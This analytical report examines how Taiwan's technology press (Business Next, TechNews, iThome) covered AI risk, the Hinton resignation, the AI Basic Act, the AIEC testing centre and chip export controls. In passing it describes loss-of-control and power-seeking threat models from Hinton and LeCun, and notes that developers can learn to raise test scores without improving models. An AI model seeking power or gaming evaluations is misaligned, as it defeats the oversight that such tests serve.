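# How Taiwan's technology press reported AI risk and governance, 2016 to 2025

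## The three outlets and the Chinese vocabulary of AI risk

Business Next (數位時代), TechNews (科技新報) and iThome are Chinese-language technology news outlets in Taiwan. Between 2016 and 2025 all three covered artificial intelligence (AI) and its perceived dangers. Taiwan's position is unusual because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, on which AI models run, and China claims the island as its own territory. In December 2025 the legislature also passed a framework law on AI, the AI Basic Act (人工智慧基本法). A Taiwanese reader could therefore meet "AI risk" as easily in a story about a ministry's testing rules or an American ban on chip sales as in one about a scientist's fear of runaway machines.

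The evidence below comes from individual articles, not a count of everything the outlets published. An article proves that an outlet printed a claim, when it did so and on whose authority, but not that it printed such claims often. The outlets may also have covered events for which no article turned up.

### Who publishes the outlets, and for whom

Three media professionals, Hung-Tze Jan, Fei-peng Ho and Katie Chen, founded Business Next Publishing Corporation in 1999, according to Business Next's *Next Business Explorer and Enabler*. The company covers what it calls the "new economy" for readers in business. Business Next's *Taiwan’s Leading New Economy Media Group* lists a management magazine, training courses, a yearly startup fair in Taipei and more than 1,000 events besides the news. It also says the company began as "Taiwan's first tech magazine", which is hard to reconcile with iThome's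 founding date of 1997. Business Next specialises in interviews with executives. Its biography of the chief writer, *王志仁John Wang*, names Bill Gates, Andy Grove of Intel and Jack Ma of Alibaba among the interviewees, and puts subscriptions at over 50,000, web and print combined. Relying on such interviews is a drawback in covering AI risk, because the people who grant them mostly build or sell technology.

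TechNews is the youngest of the three and the only one that began online, in the second half of 2013. Its standard self-description, found for instance on TechNews' *Unwire HK* page, lists information technology, semiconductors, energy and medicine among its subjects, and its slogan advertises trends and inside stories for "the market" and people in the industry. Sister sites serve gadget buyers, investors and readers interested in information security. TechNews itself also publishes a lot for investors. On July 10, 2025, it posted revenue notices on four listed companies within ten minutes, under the byline "earnings assistant" (財報助手), including one that put the June revenue of the chip designer Andes Technology (晶心科) at NT$107 million, up 25.7 percent on May. The site's menu has the same slant. In July 2026, the menu above TechNews' *美國 AI 州級法規潮來襲，但執法資源匱乏恐讓新法淪為「象徵性法律」* (2026), an article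 on whether American states can enforce their new AI laws, listed semiconductors first among the news sections. The AI section had eight subdivisions, all of them products or companies such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, with none for safety or regulation.

iThome started in 1997 as a weekly magazine for people who run the computer systems of companies. By its own account 30 percent of its readers are middle or senior managers and 40 percent work in technology departments. It does a good deal of its own reporting. Since 2005 its journalists have built up a stock of more than 700 interviews with chief information officers, and since 2008 iThome has surveyed corporate computing in Taiwan every year, with 70 to 80 percent of the answers coming from the heads of IT departments. It also organises CYBERSEC, a conference on information security (資安), the protection of data and computer systems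 against intrusion, leaks and attack. For iThome that field is both a reporting beat and a line of business.

The outlets publish little about who owns them. Business Next names its publishing company and founders but not its shareholders, and TechNews and iThome name no owner in their profiles.

### Compiled reports and original reporting

Much foreign news reaches Taiwanese readers as compiled reports (編譯), which a local editor writes from foreign reports without new interviews. In original reporting, the outlet's own journalist questions the people concerned, attends the event or reads the documents. The difference affects whose views an article carries. The opinions in a compiled report come from people a foreign newsroom chose to interview, and the local editor decides only which opinions to keep, what order to put them in and what headline to use.

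A May 2023 report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is one example (TechNews, 2023). Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, had explained his resignation to *The New York Times*. The report opens by crediting the newspaper, quotes Hinton and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, and lists two English-language articles at the end. It quotes nobody from Taiwan, so it is not evidence of what Taiwanese experts thought about Hinton's warning.

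TechNews still made its own editorial choices. On the day the *Times* published its story, Hinton complained on Twitter that it implied he had left Google in order to criticise the company. He wrote that he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. TechNews embedded the English tweet in full, but its Chinese translation starts only after the complaint. A reader who skipped the English would think Hinton was adding to the newspaper's account, not correcting it. Much of the article is also about Google's business: the $44 million it paid for the company of Hinton and two students, its alarm at Microsoft's new version of the Bing search engine, and its plans for the chatbot Bard. That focus suits an outlet with so many investors among its readers, though the article doesn't show that this was the motive.

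Some compiled reports are less open about their origins. The opening lines of TechNews' 2026 article on American state laws credit the argument to "the latest analysis" (最新分析) without naming an analyst. The byline is the editorial desk's, and the web address contains an English headline, so the desk probably worked from an English original. iThome publishes many interviews, but it also compiles reports. On its *Linux* topic page, the summary of a May 2026 item names the British technology site The Register as the source, so readers can check the original. The item covers AI tools that find flaws in the Linux operating system and the complaint that they also produce too many duplicate reports.

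Outlets also publish text that their own staff did not write, such as news agency dispatches (wire copy), articles from partner sites and analysts' columns. TechNews links to a list of content partners in its menu and keeps author pages for outside publications. One of these pages, *品玩*, belongs to PingWest, a technology site in mainland China. Another, *創業小聚*, bears the name of Business Next's startup community, and its web address contains "bn_next". So a piece on TechNews may come from a competitor, and two outlets with the same story may not be independent sources. Whether the writer works in Taipei or Beijing also matters when the subject is a Chinese AI model or an American restriction on chips.

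The members' area of TechNews has a column called 拓墣觀點, "Topology's view". Topology Research Institute is a market research firm that TrendForce acquired in January 2015, according to TrendForce's *About Us* page. TrendForce, based in Taipei, sells analysis of memory chips, displays and other electronics to companies in those industries. Forecasts in such a column may be very well informed, but they are the opinion of a firm with paying clients in the trade, not a reporter's findings.

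### Three senses of "AI risk"

Loss of control is the danger that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it and they cannot stop it. Its extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. TechNews' report on Hinton covers this in one sentence, saying that someone asked him before he left Google how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he replied that it was not inconceivable. People who worry about loss of control usually want slower development or more research into keeping AI systems in check.

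Many other harms can occur without an AI escaping human control. A lender's system may reject applicants from one group more often than others, or a swindler may fake a relative's voice with a program that works exactly as instructed. These harms call for law and testing, with remedies already used for other products, namely warning labels, liability and checks by an independent laboratory. The AI Basic Act, which Taiwan's Presidential Office promulgated as *人工智慧基本法* (2026), mainly addresses risks of this kind. Article 5 requires the government to prevent uses of AI that unlawfully injure people or their property, discriminate, mislead or deceive.

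In the national security sense, AI is a risk because it can shift power between states or help a hostile state infiltrate another. These stories cover who may buy advanced chips and the risk that foreign models could pass a ministry's data to another government. The remedies include bans and export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to named countries or firms. Taiwan is both a possible target and a chip producer whose exports depend on other governments' controls.

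News articles seldom contain only one of these. Besides extinction, the Hinton report mentions lost jobs and a flood of fake pictures that nobody can tell from real ones, which are the kinds of harm that laws address. Even Article 5 of the Act has "national security" in the same sentence as false advertising. Sorting the claims within a news article therefore makes more sense than sorting whole articles.

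Cyberattacks are hard to assign to one kind of risk. In June 2026 iThome's *Claude* topic page carried a story about a warning from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had found that models can study a published software patch and, within hours, produce a working attack on machines that haven't installed it. If a criminal gang does this, it is a matter for law and testing; if a foreign army does it, it is a matter of national security. If an AI system did it without instructions, it would be a case of lost control. The technique is the same in all three cases, so readers can only tell which kind of risk is at stake from the rest of the story.

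### 安全: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) can mean either safety, which is protection against accidents and unintended harm, or security, which is protection against deliberate attack. A Taiwanese writer can therefore use AI安全 without specifying which is meant, whereas an English writer has to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security". Security has a more precise word, 資安, short for 資訊安全 ("information security"), but safety has no everyday short form of its own.

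The problem arose in drafting the fourth principle of the AI Basic Act, headed 資安與安全. Since 資安 already covers information security, 安全 should mean safety here, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) translates the heading as "Cyber Security and Safety" in its English-language *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*.

The sentence beneath the heading is less clear. It states that the development and use of AI should include information-security measures that guard against 安全 threats and attacks and ensure that systems are robust and have 安全性, the quality of being safe or secure. The threats are clearly threats to security, since they are paired with "attacks". Only the closing 安全性 could also mean safety in the English sense. The English page by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also emphasizes security, offering "rigorous cyber security protections" under "Ensuring Safety and Robustness".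 A reader who knows the term AI safety from the debate over loss of control would expect measures against systems with aims of their own, but would find protection against hackers. Elsewhere in the Presidential Office's text, 安全 appears in 國家安全, national security, and in 經濟安全, economic security, which in that passage concerns workers' livelihoods.

Newsrooms are no more consistent. On June 8, 2026, iThome attached the keyword AI安全 to a story about a website that posed as the download page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and installed malware that steals data. In English, this would be a security story, not a safety story. Two stories from the following week, about software flaws and Claude, have the keyword AI資安 instead. The keyword AI安全 alone doesn't show which meaning applies, so a reader who clicked on it looking for stories about uncontrolled AI would find this one about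 malware. The body of an article is a better guide, since 安全 most likely means security if the story involves an attacker and means safety if the problem comes from the system's own behaviour.

Other terms are less ambiguous. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, is 對齊, literally "lining up". Outside AI the word mostly refers to things like the margins of a document, so a general reader needs an explanation. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is usually 超級智慧, or 超智慧 for short. Writers in mainland China use 智能 for "intelligence" where Taiwanese writers use 智慧, which can help to identify a republished text. Trustworthy AI is 可信任 AI or 可信賴 AI, a term used more by regulators than by people who fear extinction. Under the fifth principle of the AI Basic Act, AI gains trustworthiness (可信任度) when its output comes with proper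 disclosure or labels.

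## Reports on extinction warnings and on safety at Western AI labs

Between 2016 and 2023, well-known scientists and executives warned the public that people might misuse AI or that the machines might escape human control, and many warnings combined both fears. Only one article on these warnings turned up from the three outlets, TechNews' report on Geoffrey Hinton, so it doesn't show how Business Next or iThome treated them. The article is short enough to check almost line by line against what Hinton said, and the comparison shows which of his fears it conveyed to Taiwanese readers.

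### The warnings before Hinton's

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The popular science magazine 科學人 (2016) explained the training to Taiwanese readers the next month. The program first trained on about 30 million moves by strong players on an internet Go server. At that stage it would have struggled to beat even a second-dan player, and Lee held the ninth and highest rank. It then played against itself, raising the scores of positions that led to a win and lowering those of positions that led to a loss. The match mattered to people who worried about control because self-play had enabled a machine to surpass the humans it learned from without further examples from them.

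The physicist Stephen Hawking told a conference in Lisbon in November 2017 that effective AI might be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know." Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, noted that Hawking had sounded surer a week earlier, when he told *Wired* that AI would eventually replace humans.

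In February 2019, OpenAI raised a more practical concern, that people might use a text generator to do harm, even if the generator had no aims of its own. The company had trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and release a much smaller one.

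The open letter of March 2023 combined both fears. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, and whether they should build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them. Although the letter warned of losing control of civilisation, the longer-term remedies it listed were mostly ordinary regulation: new authorities, watermarks on AI output, audits, certification and liability for harm.

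This letter also reached Taiwan outside the news media. Someone sent a Chinese translation to Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking community that people can consult through the messaging app LINE. The volunteer who answered confirmed that the letter was real, added that some experts disagreed with it, and linked to an article of March 30, 2023, in the Taiwanese magazine *CommonWealth* (天下雜誌). Its headline translates as "What is wrong with Musk's open letter on 'pausing AI research'?" But Elon Musk was only one of the signatories, and the message on Cofacts lists him third. It lists Yoshua Bengio first, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI. Any doubts about Musk's motives don't apply to Bengio's reasons for signing.

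The translation was poor. It uses the mainland term 人工智能 for "artificial intelligence", and in several places it writes 係統 for "system" where the correct form is 系統. Software that converts simplified characters into traditional ones often makes this mistake, so the text probably came from such a program. The English letter also asks for AI systems that are more "aligned", but the Chinese uses 一致 ("consistent") instead of 對齊. A system can be consistent in pursuing the wrong goal, so anyone who knew the letter only from this version would have missed one of its central technical demands.

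### What TechNews kept of the Hinton interview

Although TechNews credits *The New York Times*, neither of the two English headlines in its source list is the newspaper's own. One is from a story by Thomas Ricker in The Verge, an American technology site, that mostly summarized the *Times* interview. At least some of Hinton's words therefore probably passed through two newsrooms before anyone in Taipei translated them. A report compiled this way can omit material that an earlier editor cut, without the local editor knowing.

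The opening quotation has such a gap. Hinton says he used to think "that" was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thinks so. In the *Times*, "that" was AI becoming smarter than people. In TechNews' version, it can only refer to the preceding clause, which says that AI is coming faster than he imagined. By May 2023 AI had plainly come already, and many readers would have tried ChatGPT, so the Chinese sentence sounds like a remark about the speed of the industry. Hinton was giving a new estimate of when machines would surpass human intelligence, and everything he feared about losing control depends on that estimate.

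TechNews also leaves out why Hinton changed his mind. He was partly extrapolating from recent progress. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he told the *Times*, in a passage that The Standard's *Scary warning as Godfather of AI quits Google* carried in Hong Kong. He added that projecting the same difference forward was frightening. The record of those years gives his argument some support. In 2019 OpenAI claimed only "rudimentary reading comprehension" for GPT-2, and four years later the signatories of the pause letter described AI as competitive with humans at general tasks. The signatories were arguing for a pause, however, and a trend can flatten. Without Hinton's reasoning, TechNews's readers could not weigh these points and had to take his change of mind on his authority.

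Hinton's other reason was about how computers learn. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had come to see the relationship between human and digital intelligence differently. He told the BBC that same week that many copies of one AI model can learn separately and share what they learn at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out. Human beings have to teach each other slowly, through language. If Hinton is right, AI could overtake people even without matching the brain in other respects, because it pools experience so much faster. TechNews reports none of this. It also leaves out his age, 75, which he gave as part of his reason for leaving. It does report that he had cut his hours to 20 percent of full time in March 2022 and later moved to a new team, which suggests a gradual retirement more than a sudden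 protest.

The reports conveyed fears about misuse and everyday harm best. TechNews ties Hinton's regret about his life's work to lost jobs and the spread of false information. It then quotes him, in a single quotation, as consoling himself that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, "but" (但) it is hard to know how to stop bad people using it for bad things. The Standard prints the remark about bad actors separately, after a passage on competition between technology companies, and without a "but". Joined together, the two remarks read as a confession that his excuse does not cover the damage. The TechNews report adds to this impression by introducing Hinton's views three times with 坦言 ("admits frankly"), although he had arranged to give the interview and wanted people to hear his opinions.

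The translation is more careful on extinction. It keeps the double negative of Hinton's "not inconceivable", though the Chinese is awkward (並不會無法想像). An editor could easily have made the remark more dramatic by changing it to "possible" or "likely". But TechNews doesn't mention that the remark came from an interview with the American broadcaster CBS in March. The sentence also comes with no explanation of how AI could kill everyone, so it gives readers little to agree or disagree with.

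The report is favourable to Google. According to the *Times*, Hinton thought that until the previous year the company had been a "proper steward" of AI, careful not to release anything that might do harm. TechNews writes that he was quite satisfied with Google's 管理技術. The phrase can just about mean "handling of the technology", but "management skills" is the more natural reading, and it turns a judgement about caution into praise for how the company was run. The sentence adds that his satisfaction lasted until Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine and Google declared an emergency. A careful reader could still infer that competition had weakened a safeguard, though someone reading quickly would see only a company under pressure from a rival.

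### Hinton's correction about Google

TechNews left untranslated Hinton's complaint, made in a tweet, that the *Times* had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. The complaint concerned a passage explaining that Hinton had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. Readers could easily infer from this that he resigned in order to criticise them.

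DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) had no more space than TechNews but included the objection. The German broadcaster quoted the same tweet and added, in one clause, that Hinton was denying he had left so that he could criticise Google freely.

The omission distorted Hinton's own position less than it might seem. TechNews had never told its readers that he left to attack Google, and the part of the tweet it translated gives his real motive and his remark that Google had acted very responsibly. But readers who had only the Chinese text did not learn that Hinton had publicly disputed how the *Times* presented him. TechNews relied on the *Times* for more of his views two paragraphs later, and these readers had no reason to treat those passages with extra care.

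A mistake in Hong Kong suggests that the *Times* was not the only possible source of error. The Standard reported that Hinton told the *Times* that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". Those words are from the first sentence of the pause letter, which the *Times* also quoted in its article. Most likely, someone misattributed them to Hinton while rewriting the story. TechNews avoided this error by leaving the phrase out.

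### The critics and the extinction statement

The only other person quoted in the TechNews report, Google's Jeff Dean, said that the company remained committed to a responsible approach and was learning about new risks while "innovating boldly". TechNews fairly describes this as an attempt to soften the blow of the resignation. Dean's statement does not answer Hinton, because a responsible company could still be unable to control a machine more intelligent than its staff, and because Hinton's complaint about competition was that it puts any single company that shows restraint at a disadvantage.

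TechNews made the field look more united than it was. Its second paragraph mentions Bengio and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, only as the scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton. Bengio had signed the pause letter. LeCun had publicly declined to, and he argued in the following weeks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting a human urge to dominate onto machines, which have no such urge unless somebody builds it in. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings ambition, but it is weaker against Hinton, who worried that a system with an ordinary goal might seek more control because control helps with nearly any goal. The dispute depends on whether engineers can give a capable system goals that never make gaining power useful to it, and in May 2023 nobody had shown that they could.

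The split became easier to see on May 30, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Meta's leaders did not, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

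The statement is so short that people with very different views could sign it. It contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no account of how it might happen and no policy, so an executive could sign it and continue training larger models. The pause letter, by contrast, had asked for something specific that a laboratory could refuse. The signatures are good evidence that the fear had spread beyond a fringe, since the executives who signed had commercial reasons to play it down, but they are much weaker evidence that the fear is correct. The Center for AI Safety also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but the poll measures public worry rather than the danger itself.

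TechNews referred to one signatory, Ilya Sutskever, without naming him, reporting that one of the two students who had founded a company with Hinton later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Readers would soon have found his name useful, because in November 2023 he was among the board members who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* that Altman formally returned to the post two weeks after his removal. Sutskever and Jan Leike also led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Both men resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

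## Taiwan's AI Basic Act and the AI Evaluation Center in the news

On July 15, 2024, two months after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC, 國科會) published the first official draft of the AI Basic Act. The draft dealt with subsidies, personal data, liability and lost jobs, but barely addressed machines more intelligent than people. Searches found no newsroom articles by Business Next, TechNews or iThome on the Act, its drafts, or the state's AI testing centre and its results, so it is unknown how the three framed the law, whom they quoted and whether they gave space to its critics. Other newspapers, lawyers and campaigners did write about the law, and the official texts are public.

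### From a legislators' bill to a law of twenty articles

Legislators began work on an AI basic act before the government did. In May 2019, Hsu Yu-jen (許毓仁) and 20 other legislators proposed a basic act on AI development, as the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin recounts in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026). The Taiwan People's Party, a small opposition party, proposed its own bill in September 2022. The NSTC started work only in 2024.

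The National Science and Technology Council's draft of the AI Basic Act had 18 articles and seven principles, according to *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024), a notice by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO. The principles were sustainable development, human autonomy, privacy, information security and safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. The final law kept them with small changes. The public had 60 days to comment on the draft, according to *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024), a notice to clients by the international law firm K&L Gates.

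The NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet on October 22, 2024. On February 26, 2025, the cabinet handed the work to MODA because, according to Chang, AI now touched on national security and people's rights, and MODA was already responsible for risk management and data governance. Public hearings and review meetings began that April, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. The cabinet approved MODA's version on August 28, the legislature passed the Act on December 23, and the Presidential Office promulgated its 20 articles on January 14, 2026.

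The legislature made important changes to the cabinet's text. The cabinet had named no authority in charge of the Act, but legislators insisted on one and chose the NSTC, which had lost the drafting to MODA ten months earlier. MODA kept the risk framework and the testing tools. Legislators also created a national AI strategy committee under the premier, which must meet at least once a year. Chang notes that the cabinet had resisted the committee, arguing that its existing cross-ministry meetings could handle an emergency.

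Article 10 of the cabinet's version would have let the government set standards and tracing mechanisms to make AI-driven decisions easier to verify and for humans to control, according to the summary in TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025). The text that Taiwan's Presidential Office promulgated has no such article, though its second principle includes that AI should permit human oversight. Article 10 would not have required the government to act, and it concerned automated decisions in general, but it was the part of the cabinet's version that came closest to addressing the fear of losing control of AI.

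### What a basic act binds

Taiwan has basic acts for education, indigenous peoples and the oceans, among other fields. A basic act sets the direction for government policy and leaves the detailed rules to later legislation. Chang classifies the AI Basic Act as soft law because it addresses the government rather than companies or individuals and sets no penalties of its own. He puts the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore in the same group, and contrasts them with the European Union and South Korea, whose AI laws carry fines.

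If a bank's AI model turns down one group of applicants more often than another, no one can fine the bank for breaching the Act's sixth principle, which calls for fairness. The bank could be liable under an existing law that forbids the discrimination. Otherwise, the financial regulator would first have to decide that lending models need a rule and write one that follows MODA's risk framework. Article 18 gives the government until January 2028, two years after the Act took effect, to pass, amend or repeal rules as the Act requires. Until then, where existing law doesn't cover an issue, ministries consult the NSTC and interpret the law in line with the Act.

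According to the Central News Agency's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架* (2026), MODA published the risk classification framework on July 7, 2026. The framework sorts 20 kinds of risk into three groups: flaws in a system's design, problems in its operation and interactions with people, and effects on society and the environment. The groups are based on where risks arise, not how severe they are, so each ministry still has to judge which uses in its own field are dangerous enough to restrict. The legislature had also demanded studies of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender. The Central News Agency reported later that month that experts put deepfakes among the top three risks in all three studies.

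### Protection, promotion and the critics

Writers could accurately present the 2024 draft as either a safeguard or an industrial programme. Shan's *Taipei Times* article, *NSTC proposes draft act to manage AI development*, began with the sorting of AI applications by risk and left subsidies and tax incentives almost to the end. TIPLO opened its summary with the government's duty to promote AI and offer rewards or tax breaks. Both pieces were written within days of the draft, and neither quoted a critic. Halfway through, Shan's article turned from the law to a military research institute's offer to help the armed forces counter deepfakes from a hostile state.

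The critics thought the draft put promoting AI first. In *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights objected that the draft gave no concrete way to put its principles into practice. It pointed to AI projects within the government. The Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, was using generative AI to draft criminal rulings, the justice ministry had an opaque system for predicting who would reoffend, and the health insurance administration planned to work with Google on assessing the risk of diabetes. The draft encouraged such projects without setting a procedure for agencies to follow.

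The association's most serious objection was to a clause in the draft that required officials to interpret other laws so as to "not hinder the development of new technologies". It feared that this would raise the Act above the Personal Data Protection Act and the rules on finance and medical devices. These already give some protection against harmful AI, so on this reading the draft would have made Taiwan less safe than having no AI law.

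The Judicial Reform Foundation, a legal campaign group, supported legislation but compared the draft to a train that could accelerate but had no brakes. It contrasted the draft with other basic acts, such as the one on education, which gives students rights and obliges the government to provide a remedy when someone violates them. The AI draft contained no rights, no list of forbidden uses, no authority in charge and no deadline. Ministries "may" adopt risk standards, but the draft did not require them to. Because the liability rules excluded research and development, a company could avoid them by calling its product a trial.

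In response, the Ministry of Digital Affairs presented the Act as a way to balance development with security, and hoped it would help Taiwan move beyond its strength in chips to combinations of hardware and software. A light law also has practical advantages, because the technology changes quickly and a health ministry knows more about diagnostic software than the drafters of a general statute do. The foundation replied that vagueness could hurt industry too, since companies may hold back when they cannot tell what rules are coming. The light framework will have been a sensible first step if the ministries write those rules by 2028. Otherwise, the critics' concern about weak safeguards will have been justified.

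On several points the final text meets the objections:

- Article 2 names an authority in charge, and Article 18 sets the two-year deadline.
- Ministries now "shall" write risk-based rules, though only as the management of risk in their field requires.
- Article 17 still exempts research from the liability rules, but not once a developer tests a system in real conditions or sells a product built on it. That closes much of the gap the foundation had found.
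- Article 19 obliges government bodies to assess the risks when they use AI themselves, and to adopt rules or internal controls.

The Act still contains no enforceable personal rights and no list of banned uses. During the cross-party talks on the bill, the Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?* again asked for both, including a right to an explanation of an automated decision and a right to opt out of one. Chang, who is not a campaigner, agrees about the rights and considers their absence a worse defect than the lack of penalties.

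The clause on new technology came back in another form as Article 11, which was not in the cabinet's version but was proposed by two groups of legislators. It directs officials to give priority to promoting new technology and services where laws conflict, provided they respect the seven principles. Chang doubts that it can do what the human rights association feared from the earlier clause. In Taiwanese law a special statute prevails over a general one, and he argues that a basic act cannot reverse that order, so copyright law, for example, would still override Article 11. He is probably right about a case that reaches a court. But officials also apply laws without a judge, and in a doubtful case the clause gives them a reason to side with the developer. Chang also finds a plain mistake in the article, which directs the government to provide "fair use", the freedom to use copyrighted work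 without permission, though only the legislature or the courts can grant it.

A third reading treats the Act as a list of tasks for programmers. It appears on iT邦幫忙, a community site run by iThome where users publish their own posts. *Day 08：基本法第四條*, by an engineer with the pen name 熊熊工程師 (2026), attaches practical steps to each of the seven principles. For sustainable development, these include choosing an efficient model and recording how much computing it uses. The post, from August 2026, is part of an entry in iThome's annual writing contest and not the work of its newsroom, so it shows only that one reader found the law useful in this way. Its steps also go beyond the law, because Article 4 directs the government, not programmers, to follow the principles. Developers who expect ministries to turn the principles into rules may still be wise to start early.

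### The language model that gave China's National Day

In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial chatbot online. Its Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) Lab had adapted Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, to traditional Chinese. When asked who "our country's leader" was, the chatbot named Xi Jinping, the president of China, according to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024). When asked for the date of National Day, which Taiwan was about to celebrate, it gave China's date, October 1, instead of Taiwan's, October 10. Ting and Chung (2023), in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*, reported that the lab removed the model from its website after the National Day answer.

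In an interview on the Liberty Times website, Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, said the chatbot's training had gone awry, and the article pointed to web content from China in the training data. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and it had not escaped anyone's control. A language model reproduces patterns in its training text, and far more Chinese text comes from the mainland than from Taiwan. In text from the mainland, "our country" usually means the People's Republic. The chatbot's answers would have been correct in Beijing, so the model would have passed a general accuracy test written there.

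### What the AI Evaluation Center tests

Two months later, on December 6, 2023, MODA opened the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC) at the National Taipei University of Technology (Taipei Tech). Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023) does not mention the CKIP model, and the short interval does not prove that one led to the other. Representatives of Meta, Microsoft and TAIDE, a government-backed Taiwanese language model, attended the opening. MODA had by then chosen ten test items for language models: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security.

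Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, thought this was the broadest range of any such centre in the world. The list is long partly because MODA, according to Tang, combined several existing catalogues, so an item could qualify even if only one of them included it. The sources were the American standards institute NIST, the International Organization for Standardization, the European Union and ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's collection of known attacks on AI systems. The ten headings give little indication of how hard the tests are. Loss of control is not among the ten. It could fall under safety, but Tang explained that item mainly as an evaluation of effects on society.

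AIEC's steering committee decides what to assess, and a development laboratory builds tools for each item. Test laboratories then run the tools on a model and give its developer a report. The government planned to pilot the laboratories itself before private ones joined, in what Tang called a two-tier system. Software can score some items automatically, while others need expert reviewers or input from the public. For example, a program can check whether a chatbot like the CKIP model knows the date of National Day, but people have to judge whether its description of an ethnic group is fair.

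TAIDE was evaluated first, as a pilot. Tang invited other developers to join and offered them continuing reports as they updated their models, based partly on test questions they could not get elsewhere. This helps companies that lack the means to write their own tests of Taiwanese knowledge, but a developer who receives a score after every update can learn to improve the score without improving the model. Timmy Lin, speaking for AIEC, said the centre also planned tests for systems that recognise objects, classify sounds or generate images, and for models that combine several kinds of input.

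### What a test result obliges anyone to do

A test result does not by itself oblige anyone to act. In March 2024, MODA's Administration for Digital Industries issued its testing rules as draft "reference guidelines", *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), with a chapter of recommended measures. The AI Basic Act did not make them a condition for selling AI. Article 5 directs MODA and other agencies to provide or recommend evaluation tools, which ministries can use in preventing harm. If a ministry, after consulting MODA, finds that a product is a high-risk application, the product must carry clear precautions or warnings. This is the closest the Act comes to imposing a direct duty on companies, and it depends on the ministry's finding rather than on a test score. Chang describes AIEC's role as helping ministries reach such findings.

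In a September 2026 post on iThome's community site, the engineer 熊熊工程師 makes the system sound stricter than it is. The post compares it to road safety, where a car must pass inspection before it can have licence plates, and says the same logic applies to an AI product about to go "on the road". AI models in Taiwan do not have to pass a comparable inspection before they reach users. The post is more convincing on a smaller point, that government tenders and security self-assessment forms name the testing and certifying bodies. A supplier that wants a public contract may therefore have a commercial reason to get tested, even though the Act does not require it.

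Digital Affairs Minister Lin Yi-ching said in a speech reported by Taiwan News that AIEC had assessed 163 large language models by August 2026. He named three criteria: comprehension of traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society and alignment with Taiwan's values. He said the assessments were meant to help users understand different models' capabilities and risks. The CKIP chatbot would have done badly on the second criterion and probably the third. Lin's list omits privacy and resistance to attack, which were both among the original ten items, so AIEC may not have put all 163 models through the full set of tests.

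Lin uses "alignment" to mean that a model's answers suit Taiwan, which is all that AIEC checks, while researchers who worry about control use it to refer to a system's goals. AIEC's kind of alignment is easier to test, but it is harder to agree on what the right result is. National Day has one correct date, but Taiwanese voters disagree about many of their country's values, so a model's score on questions about those values depends on who wrote the questions.

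## Chips, export controls and Chinese models as security risks

Most of the rules on who may buy AI hardware come from Washington, and they affect Taiwan mainly through Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes chips that other firms design, including Nvidia, whose processors train most of the world's large AI models. According to AFP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export blacklist* (2025), Taiwan makes more than half of the world's semiconductors and almost all of the high-end ones. When the United States stops a Chinese firm from buying an AI processor, a Taiwanese factory may lose the order, so US security rules are also business news in Taiwan.

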